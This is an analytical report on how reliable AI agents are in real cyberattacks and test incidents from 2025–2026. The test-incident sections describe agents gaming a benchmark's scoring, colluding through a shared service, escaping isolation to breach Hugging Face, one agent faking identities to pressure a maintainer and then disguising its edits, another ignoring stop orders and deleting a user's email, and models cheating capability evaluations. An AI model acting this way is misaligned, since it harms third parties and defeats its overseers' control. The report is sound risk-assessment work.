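Four cases have enough detail to compare. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to spy on companies and governments. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, covers a Russian-speaking attacker who broke into hundreds of firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the records of a hacker in China whose agent ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek.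 Lagonsin's *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (2026) summarises research by the Israeli security company Dream, which found an archive of files from an intrusion into Taiwan's government.

| Case | Targets | Confirmed successes | Agent errors | Human decisions | Defences that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | About 30 organisations | "A handful" | Invented and overstated findings | Choice of targets, approval of the main steps | Unknown |
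| Firewall campaign, January–February 2026 | Unknown | Over 600 devices | Fragile code | The operator ran the attack; AI wrote tools and plans | Software updates, closed services |
| Unit 42 case, May 2026 | 84 copies of one product, about 100 of another | None by the agent | Opened the operator's files to the internet | The initial task, perhaps nothing more | Log-in requirements, restrictive settings |
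| Taiwan, July 2026 | One government and connected organisations | 85 accounts, over 2,500 staff records | Unknown | Disputed | A log-in check that blocked one backdoor |

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing it and banning accounts. The operators chose the targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Copies of Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

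People decided when to move from scouting a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen log-ins to go further, and which data to take. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a weakness and attacking it, and a person spent two to ten minutes, or 1% to 14% of the total time, reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Someone who needed six minutes per review could supervise at least ten such agents at once.

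The operators also had to check the agent's claims carefully. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was a smaller obstacle for this group, which had people to check the results.

If "a handful" means between three and six, the group got into 10–20% of its targets. That rate does not by itself show that friction removed most of the danger, because Anthropic does not explain why the other attempts failed. The targets' defences may have held, the agent may have made mistakes, or Anthropic may have closed the accounts before the group could finish. If the account closures were responsible, the low success rate is weak evidence of how hard the targets were to attack. A few successes in thirty can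 also be valuable to a spy agency, and the victims here included major technology companies and government agencies.

Anthropic's own report gives some reasons to doubt its claim that the campaign represents a "fundamental shift" in how advanced attackers use AI. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source hacking tools, and most of its targets seem to have avoided a breach. Anthropic also cannot show how many of the same organisations the group would have breached without AI, so how much risk the AI added is unknown.

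Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck suggests asking of any reported AI attack which model ran the operation and what defenders can look for the next morning. He was commenting on the Taiwanese case in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026), but the questions apply equally to Anthropic's report. Anthropic names the model but says little about what defenders can look for. It names no victims and gives no technical traces that other companies could search for, so outsiders cannot check its count of intrusions. Anthropic also sells Claude to security teams and uses the report to recommend AI for defence.

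These objections weaken some of Anthropic's claims more than others. Anthropic's records of its own model's activity are strong evidence of how the attackers used the agent and where it went wrong. The company has much weaker evidence of how much harm resulted. The attackers' use of ordinary tools is a good argument against calling the attack technically new, but it does not make the intrusions less harmful to the victims.

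### The firewall campaign

The firewall attacker, a person or small group, was much less skilled. Amazon rates their technical ability as low to medium and found that they used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks, write tools and generate commands. From 11 January to 18 February 2026, they broke into more than 600 devices in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. They found log-in pages exposed to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on devices that didn't require a second proof of identity. Amazon saw no sign that they exploited flaws in the firewalls' software.

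The attacker had more trouble after breaking into the firewalls. They used the firewalls to enter the networks behind them, and in several organisations they took the complete database of account passwords. Elsewhere they failed repeatedly because the victim had updated its software, closed the services the attack needed or used a version without the flaw. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan. Their notes on one victim describe its key systems as "well-protected". According to Amazon, they moved on to easier targets when they met strong defences.

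The figure of 600 is hard to convert into a success rate because Amazon does not say how many firewalls the attacker tried. Some of the devices belonged to the same organisation, so there were fewer victims than devices. Amazon believes the attacker was preparing for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but its account covers only the preparations.

The case is good evidence that basic defences stopped this attacker in early 2026, but weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker with a newer agent. Amazon attributes many of the failures to the attacker's inability to fix a failed attack or improvise, and AISI's agents did both on Zero Energy without human help.

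### An agent that abandoned a failed target

Unit 42 recovered a session from 7 May 2026 in which an agent changed targets on its own. The researchers found no instructions from the operator after the initial task. The agent first tried to exploit a flaw in a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 copies of the tool on the internet, one of them a vulnerable version, but the attack failed because it required settings that the target did not have. The agent noted that the number it could exploit was "probably 0" and that it should look for flaws affecting more systems.

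It then compared ten product families and chose a workflow tool with about 647,000 copies online, 25,209 of them in China. It sampled roughly 100 Chinese systems and identified three with vulnerable versions. The attack needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, which the agent noticed only after it had started examining targets. It found no such form, so this attack failed too, and the recovered record ends there.

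Unit 42 argues that the agent came close to succeeding and that targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. The small sample gives this some support. The agent found no suitable system among 100, but if that sample was random, up to 3% of the Chinese systems, or about 750, could still have been open to the attack (at 95% confidence). The true number could also be close to zero. Unit 42's parent company sells protection against such attacks.

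The hacker had more success with manual attacks than with the agent. Across the whole operation, Unit 42 counted more than 460 targets and confirmed that the hacker stole data from three organisations and could run commands on 11 other systems. All 14 successes, about 3% of the known targets, came from the manual campaigns. The hacker had also deleted a list of further targets, so the counts of targets and successes are both incomplete. The manual attacks used different flaws from the agent's, so the results are a poor comparison of person and agent. They are still consistent with the finding by Irregular and Wiz that agents are much less effective when they have to choose their own targets.

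The agent made its most damaging mistake when the hacker sent a command to share files. It opened the whole home folder to the internet, including access keys, target lists and records of its own sessions, which is how Unit 42 learned of the operation. An unreliable agent can therefore also make an attacker more likely to get caught, although a more careful operator could prevent this particular error by giving the agent a separate computer.

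### The intrusion into Taiwan's government

If Dream's account is accurate, the agents in the Taiwanese case were far more effective. Over about four days, the attackers' software launched 12 waves of attacks, with up to eight agents running in parallel. When a defence blocked one route, the agents searched public sources for others and ranked them by likely success. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the agents mapped 21 connected government systems. The attackers also moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

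Separate agents rechecked findings before the system treated them as confirmed. In the espionage campaign less than a year earlier, people had to do this checking. Dream's account suggests that attackers can hand much of it to other agents. It is unclear how many false findings still got through.

The agents used familiar weaknesses, such as passwords that anyone could work out from staff numbers and a shared log-in system that did not ask for a second proof of identity. They also searched sample code for the log-in system for unknown flaws, but Hogue-Spears points out that this produced no confirmed way into the live systems. The difficulty of finding new flaws did little to protect the government, because the agents could get in through familiar ones.

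Hogue-Spears has other reservations. Dream did not name the model or publish technical traces that others could check. In its report's summary, Dream claims that the attackers installed backdoors, but in the detailed account it says that a log-in requirement blocked one. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has since confirmed that attackers used AI agents against government agencies in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The figures for accounts and records still come from Dream.

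The two accounts also differ on how much people did. Dream says the agents worked without human direction at each step. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the ministry describes a mix of manual hacking and attacks assisted by AI agents. Both could be true if people chose the targets and took over at certain points, but the ministry's description is a reason not to call the attack fully autonomous.

SecureWorld places the four days in early July, and Taiwan's cybersecurity institute began issuing alerts on 20 July. If both dates are right, the agents had finished before the alerts went out, so the alerts could not have stopped the thefts that Dream describes. The alerts may still have prevented further damage, and individual agencies may have noticed something earlier.

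### Poor tools and skilled operators

Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, collected logs and instruction files that AI coding tools had left on attackers' computers. It concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices built malicious tools that worked but did little and were hard to improve, while skilled attackers built highly effective ones.

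This fits the firewall campaign better than it fits RAND's second study, in which an agent solved every challenge with almost no hacking knowledge in its instructions. The tasks may explain the difference, since RAND's challenges had fixed goals and known solutions, while the people Talos studied had to decide what to build and recognise when it was broken.

One operator had AI build a system for sending bulk email. The system failed to sign its messages properly throughout the logged period, and Gmail began limiting how many it would accept. The AI spent much of the recorded work fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused.

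Another operator, probably a French speaker, had AI develop a tool for stealing passwords and access keys from vulnerable websites. Talos found wrong labels, duplicated code and broken features in the tool, but it still collected a great deal, including 3,048 files in one folder alone. Its faults mattered less because the operator could keep moving through a long list of websites, whereas the mail operator depended on a few large email providers that could measure the faults and respond to them. Discounting both tools equally for poor quality would probably underestimate the danger from the password-stealing tool.

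### Does friction prevent harm or move it?

In the firewall and Unit 42 cases, an attack failed and the attacker went elsewhere. Whether these failures reduced total harm depends on what limits the attacker.

In the first stage of the firewall campaign, the attacker scanned the internet and tried common passwords on the devices they found. If the attacker was already trying every device within reach, friction such as a strong password at one company reduced the total number of victims, because they had no other company left to try instead.

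The next stage took more of the attacker's time, so giving up on one network left more time for another. Suppose half of the networks on an attacker's list are well defended. The attacker needs an hour to break into a weak network and spends an hour on a strong one before giving up. In 100 hours, the attacker breaks into 50 networks, compared with 100 if all of them were weak. If an agent can recognise a strong network in one minute, the attacker breaks into 98 in the same time. The strong networks are as safe as before, but they protect the weak ones much less because they take up so little of the attacker's time.

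Agents may already be reducing the work of choosing targets. Unit 42 estimates that the hacker's agent in its case did "hundreds of hours of manual targeting analysis in mere minutes". UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from a security operations centre at the University of Texas, argues that this removes a protection small institutions used to have. A community college might not have been worth an attacker's afternoon, but with an agent "the afternoon costs nothing". Such a college would be an additional victim. These additional victims are still a prediction, because the agent in the Unit 42 case did not fully compromise any of its targets.

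Some attackers want a particular victim. The hacker whose agent searched so widely also attacked a Malaysian government body by hand over several days, adjusting the attack and returning through an intermediary that hid its origin. The hacker's persistence depended on how much they wanted the target, so an assessor who looked only at the agent's session would wrongly conclude that this person gives up easily.

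Attackers can also look for a weaker part of the same organisation. Taiwan's ministry says that AI agents can use secondary systems, such as those for backup and testing, as stepping stones. A government may protect its main systems well and still lose data through a test server. An attacker who needs to reach one particular organisation therefore still has many possible targets if that organisation is large.

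Attackers who move to easier targets can still cause serious harm if those targets include government bodies. Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, describes an attacker who used an AI agent to compromise six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The agent helped at every stage, from the first break-in to spreading through the networks, and the attacker stole data in some cases.

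### Capability is not the same as risk

The recorded cases show what some attackers have done, but they cannot show how common such attacks are or how much harm they add. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), then at Cisco, argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that capability tests cannot show this either. They divide risk assessment into three parts: hazard identification (how someone could misuse a model), frequency analysis (how often people will do so), and consequence analysis (how much harm would follow). A test score identifies a hazard and gives some information about frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. It leaves out the consequences and attackers' other reasons for adopting or ignoring the tool.

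Lukošiūtė and Swanda name four factors that make attackers more likely to adopt an AI tool. The table compares their view of AI-written phishing (fake messages used to obtain passwords or money) with what the recorded cases suggest about agents.

| Reason to adopt | AI-written phishing, early 2025 | Agents in the recorded cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Cheaper writing, but perhaps a small part of the total cost | Taiwan's ministry says agents make attacks cheaper; no case gives a full budget |
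| Larger scale | Possible | About 30 organisations in one campaign, over 600 devices in another |
| Less skill required | Yes | Helped the firewall attacker, though Talos finds that skill still matters greatly |
| Better chance of avoiding defences | Possible, through more fluent writing | Mixed; an agent's mistake exposed one operation |

They assess consequences by considering who would adopt the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible and whether it lets more people attack. They rate phishing text low on the last two because people could already write such messages and still needed the rest of a criminal operation to profit from them.

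Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested the approach on AI models used as hacking assistants. Three leading models of the time, including GPT-4, answered at least 90% of 100 questions that an attacker might plausibly ask. The answers were correct between 33% and 55% of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, although the scores alone might have suggested a serious danger. The assistants sped up familiar techniques but did not greatly reduce costs, allow much larger operations or enable a complete novice to carry out an attack.

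They also looked for an effect in crime figures. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and made fluent writing available to any scammer. Phishing reports to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center did not rise notably in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an independent non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domain names. Its count then stayed roughly stable into 2024.

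Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that the difficulty of writing emails was never what limited phishing. If losing a supply of free domain names reduced attacks so much, making emails easier to write might make little difference. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A test of how convincing a model's emails are could therefore measure a quality that those scammers don't want.

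The counts support the narrower claim that better writing did not quickly produce a wave of reported phishing. Better writing could still have done harm, because the counts record how many attacks people noticed and do not measure how many worked. If AI doubled the share of recipients who fell for a message, the damage could double while the number of attacks stayed the same. Slow adoption could also explain the flat counts, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge.

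Their argument also differs from a discount for poor reliability, because an attacker may ignore a tool that works perfectly but solves the wrong problem, and may adopt an unreliable one if it is cheap and its failures do the attacker no harm. The framework can therefore raise an estimate of danger as well as lower it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned in 2025 that automating the later stages of a ransomware attack would be more worrying than chat assistance, because it would save labour and allow larger operations. The firewall and Taiwanese cases involve more of this automation than phishing text did, so the phishing counts are a poor guide to them.

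### What attack totals can reveal

Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025, 6% more than in 2024, according to Al-Monitor. The count does not separate attacks that used AI from those that did not, and most of it predates the agents in the 2026 cases. The modest rise therefore does not show what effect agents had, and it cannot confirm Lukošiūtė and Swanda's view.

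The total is also too large for a single serious intrusion to change it noticeably. At the 2025 rate, Taiwan would record about 10.5 million attacks during the four days of the intrusion that Dream describes. The theft of 2,500 personnel records would barely change that number, even if it were counted as several thousand attacks.

A broad effect could also be hard to detect. Suppose attackers adopt agents for 5% of all attacks, and the agents let them make twice as many of those attacks. The total would rise by 5%, which is less than Taiwan's increase for 2025. To notice the change, a statistician would need a separate count of attacks involving agents, their success rate and the losses they caused.

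Such a count would need a definition of an AI attack, and investigators have used very different evidence. Anthropic could examine its own model's activity and estimate what share of the work the model did. Amazon relied on recovered plans and on signs in the code, such as comments that only repeated function names. In a later case, eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* reports that an attacker claimed during ransom negotiations to have used leading AI models. That claim alone would be weak evidence, because an extortionist has a reason to exaggerate, but Unit 42 also found signs of several agents working in parallel.

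Two agencies could study the same year of crime and publish very different totals, depending on how strictly they define an attack that uses an AI agent. A loose definition would put a scammer who asked a chatbot to correct an email in the same category as the espionage campaign, in which an agent did most of the tactical work. A definition that required an agent to carry out the attack might exclude the firewall campaign, even though AI appears to have allowed one person or a very small group to attack hundreds of organisations' devices.

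The public record is also a biased sample. In the firewall, Unit 42 and Taiwanese cases, investigators found files that the attackers had left exposed. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because the group used a model that Anthropic could monitor. A careful attacker who ran an openly available model on private computers could have avoided both kinds of detection. The record may therefore overrepresent careless attackers relative to capable ones.

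Failed attacks are especially likely to go unrecorded. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 attacks and 60 succeed, a success rate of 6%. If half of the successes become public but only 1% of the failures do, the record will contain about 30 successes and 9 failures, and the success rate will appear to be 76%. If the attackers are spies and only 5% of their successes become public, the record will contain 3 successes and about 9 failures, and the rate will appear to be about 24%. The true rate is 6% in both cases, so an assessor cannot use the share of recorded attacks that succeeded to estimate field reliability.

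## Test agents that acted on real systems without an operator

In three incidents made public in July and August 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations although nobody had told them to. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were testing how well models could hack, and some agents went beyond the test systems. OpenAI and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI's isolation of its agents was faulty, Anthropic had misconfigured its tests, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often public products would do the same, but they show how well unreliable agents perform against real defences.

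### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The July breach began with ExploitGym, a benchmark OpenAI was using. ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to recover a hidden string called a flag. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

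From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. But they all downloaded software through the same internal service, and some discovered they could leave each other messages there. About 1,200 agents used the service as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

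Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to use could not give them the flag. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents soon worked out how to generate correct flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI had no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to evade the check they expected, and some went to Hugging Face for clues.

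On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. Early the next morning, it uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's servers reveal internal files. By that afternoon, another agent was running its own commands on the servers. According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran code on 41 of the units that process uploaded datasets, gained administrator-level access to a group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

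Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Their evidence on this point is better because they had the agents' written reasoning. But they relied on AI agents to read most of that reasoning, and they warn that they probably missed some of the errors those readers made.

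### Thousands of failures and one breach

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the intrusion. David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, wrote in SC Media that most "went nowhere". This is a plausible opinion rather than a measured failure rate. Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test* warns against calculating a rate from the total, because 4,914 of the actions came before the agents reached Hugging Face. That dividing line is approximate, since Wijk and colleagues found agents requesting access to private datasets on Hugging Face on 10 July.

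The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put about 12,700 actions on 11–13 July, the period of the breach itself. Agents could fail at nearly all of these and still get in. Suppose the breach needed five breakthroughs in a row, and each action had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the next one. Suppose each action also had a 1 in 12,700 chance of getting the agents removed, which roughly matches how long they lasted. By the formula for success before detection, they would have completed all five breakthroughs about 68% of the time.

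If each action had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of removal, the figure would have been about 3%. At the pace of 11 July, the busiest day, 1,000 actions took about three hours. In this example, the agents' unreliability would have protected Hugging Face well if defenders had typically removed them within a few hours. Hugging Face actually cut off their access on 13 July, at least 43 hours after agents first read internal files at about 04:40 on 11 July. According to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), the agents needed only 4 hours 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of servers.

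The breach is the closest thing to a test against human defenders who do not know an attack is coming. AISI's ranges had no such defenders. But it is only one case, and most of it happened over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that its response in July was slower than it could have been.

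The example also leaves out what the agents learned from each other. When one agent found a way in, it posted the method and others reproduced it. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read internal files. Participation then rose to over 90%. Because the results might help the rest, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks. Counting those runs as failures would miss what they contributed.

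Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. They are less sure how much cooperation helped overall, because the agents also duplicated work, got into conflicts and broke their own machines. Still, testing the agents in isolation would not have measured what the group could do.

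The failed actions both helped and hindered detection. Hugging Face first noticed the attack when an AI system that sorts security alerts connected several suspicious signals. But the company found that the thousands of failures made the successful route harder to see. Newsbeast's *Αδέξιο και πρόχειρο, αλλά ασταμάτητο*, which draws on a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, describes agents that made things up, repeated finished steps and hid their tracks poorly. Hugging Face still took three days to detect them. Clumsiness may therefore help defenders less than one would expect if the agent is also fast.

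The agents did worse at choosing a target than at breaking into it, as Irregular and Wiz's findings would suggest. They found nothing at Hugging Face that let them fool the scoring program, so they failed to reach their goal. But Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to Newsbeast. An assessor who counted only whether the agents reached their goal would have missed that damage.

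### Which defences held

Several defences slowed the agents or limited what they could reach, but few stopped them for long.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Isolation between OpenAI's agents | Failed; they exchanged messages through a shared service |
| OpenAI's block on internet access | Failed; it refused one agent, which then got out through flaws in the shared service |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Raised the alarm, but staff let testing continue in June and resumed it in July |
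| Hugging Face's blocks on automated visitors | Delayed the agents, which then sent requests through another organisation's system |
| Limits on what each Hugging Face server could access | Stopped one GPT-5.6 Sol agent from going further, but not some of the others |
| Controls on changes to Hugging Face's code | Kept an agent's change out of released software, though submitting it was enough to run some code |
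| Hugging Face's detection and removal | Worked, but only after agents had spread through several groups of servers |

Hugging Face was only partly responsible for ending the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process shut them down, but they do not know the cause. Hugging Face removed the remaining agents later. It is unclear how much further the agents would have gone.

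OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to agents that were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents began using a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

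OpenAI linked its agents to the breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. An assessor who counted the alerts as successful detections would therefore have overestimated the protection they gave. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers instead.

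OpenAI argues that its public products would have behaved very differently. In preliminary experiments, adding the software and instructions from its coding product cut agents' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. At that rate, fewer than seven of the 700 agents that attacked would have done so. This is a reason to expect fewer such accidents from the public product, although OpenAI ran the tests itself. It doesn't lessen the concern about an attacker whose model has no safeguards.

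### AISI's 122 runs

OpenAI redacted the exact number of agents it launched, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of them joined the attack. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, does give the number of runs, which was 122 across seven models and two cyber ranges. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

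| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% is a rate of misbehaviour, not of successful attacks, and it is not a reliable measure of Mythos 5's general tendency. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and the nine runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed.

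In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

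One refusal is weak evidence of how often such an attack would fail. If one maintainer in 50 would approve the code, an agent that approached 100 projects would have an 87% chance of getting it into at least one. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

Other people's caution also helped. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI's staff ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert. The investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

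AISI's own precautions worked less well. It had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent that avoided Tor might have continued for longer. No agent breached the barrier around AISI's internal systems, but none tried to, so this is weak evidence that the barrier is strong.

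### Anthropic's three breaches

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 placed a malicious package in a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

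On Anthropic's side, the setup failed to keep the agents away from real systems. In AISI's case, a maintainer had to approve the malicious code and refused. Anyone can publish a new package in the Python library, so the agent did not need such approval. The counts of three organisations and 15 systems indicate how far the agents got, but not which defences limited them.

They also give no success rate. Three breaches in 30 runs would be a rate of 10%, while three in 3,000 would be 0.1%. An assessor can conclude that these agents were able to breach real organisations, but not that they did so reliably.

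### When failure causes the harm

In all these cases, the agents did less damage when their attacks failed. But an agent can also do damage because it fails, and then poor reliability makes it more dangerous.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who leads alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw to suggest changes to her email inbox and wait for her approval. The agent deleted hundreds of messages. It ignored the stop orders she sent from her phone, and she had to run to her computer and shut it down by hand, according to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026). The article is a commentary written months later, and a single case cannot show how common such accidents are.

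The agent did not need any hacking skill, because Yue had already given it access to her email. A low score on a dangerous-capability test would not have protected her. The agent caused harm by failing to follow instructions, so an assessor would be wrong to rate it as less dangerous because it often failed in this way.

The Hugging Face breach involved both kinds of unreliability. The agents failed to stay within their instructions, partly because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score them. Their hacking then succeeded often enough to do damage. Agents that followed instructions more reliably would have been less likely to cause the breach. Making them better at hacking would not have reduced that likelihood, because even a perfect hacker could not have solved the impossible tasks honestly. More skilled agents that were equally willing to cheat might have done more damage.

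### Why accidents need a separate estimate

The risk of accidents depends on how many ordinary tasks people give to agents, how often an agent makes a serious mistake and how much damage each mistake does. A more reliable agent can reduce this risk while increasing the risk from attacks.

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume that people give agents one million ordinary tasks and attackers make 100 attempts.

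| | Less reliable agent | More reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious mistake per ordinary task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accidents | 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance of success per attack | 10% | 50% |
| Successful attacks | 10 | 50 |
| Total harmful incidents | 1,010 | 150 |

The total number of incidents falls by 85%, although successful attacks increase fivefold. If a successful attack does as much damage as 100 accidents, overall harm more than doubles. An assessor who counted both kinds of incident together would conclude that the more reliable agent was safer.

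Repetition helps an attacker, but it gives an ordinary user more chances of an accident. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake on each task, someone who gives it 1,000 tasks has a 63% chance of at least one such mistake. Unlike an attacker, that person can't ignore the failures and keep only the best result, because deleted messages, for example, are gone unless there is a backup.

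Mistakes and attacks also require different protections. Yue had told the agent to wait for her approval, but an instruction is weaker than software that prevents deletion until the owner approves it. A stop control that works from a phone would also have helped. Il Foglio cites a Kiteworks report that found 60% of organisations do not know how to stop a malfunctioning agent quickly. A stop control does not protect the victims of an attack, because the attacker controls the agent and wants it to continue.

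## How assessors have treated the gap between tests and the field

Nobody has measured how well a team of human defenders would stop an AI agent, so developers and governments have had to judge new models without that measurement. In their 2026 ratings and guidance, they mostly treated friction in the field as a source of uncertainty, not as a reason to lower their estimates. In the clearest exception, OpenAI kept a model's rating down because the model performed inconsistently in tests.

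### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on inability, the argument that a model could not cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". It breaks this argument down into a list of capabilities the model must not have, with evidence that it lacks each one.

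In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to cyberattacks. A developer first describes how someone could do harm with the model. It then chooses proxy tasks (safe tests that stand in for those attacks), decides how to run them, and links the results back to the main claim. AISI, which helped write the template, calls it a proof of concept. A full safety case would also have to cover matters such as whether the developer's staff are properly trained.

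The argument works only if the proxy tasks are no harder than the real attacks and the testers get as much out of the model as an attacker would. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, focus on the second condition. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, because a failure may mean only that the testers used the wrong tools. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. When another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

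Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that testing can in principle rule out misuse of a current model if the testers are better than any attacker at finding dangerous uses. They think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states. Testers can gain an advantage by using versions without safety training or by training the model further on dangerous tasks. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it, because attackers can then do the same.

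Successful test results also need checking, because a model that cheats its way to the answer has not shown that it can carry out the attack. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A genuine success establishes a minimum level of capability, but only under the conditions of the test. Taking over an undefended network does not show that an agent can take over a defended one.

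How much a test result should change an assessor's mind depends on how easy the test was. An assessor might start with a 30% belief that a model can attack well-defended networks, and assume that a model with that ability would pass a test on an undefended range 95% of the time, while one without it would pass 40% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a failure would lower the assessor's belief to about 3%, but a pass would raise it only to about 50%.

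If too small a testing budget lowers the pass rates to 60% and 20%, a failure leaves the belief at 18%, about five times as high as after a thorough test. These inputs are invented, but they show why a model's failure on an easy test can be strongly reassuring, and why it is much less so if the testers did not try hard.

### Whether friction can repair a failed argument

Once a model passes the proxy tasks, the developer can no longer claim that it lacks the ability those tasks were meant to test. The developer might still argue that the tests were easier than any real attack, so the model could be unable to do serious harm. This may be true, but the case for safety would then depend on a prediction that the model will fail under untested conditions, rather than on a failure that testers had observed.

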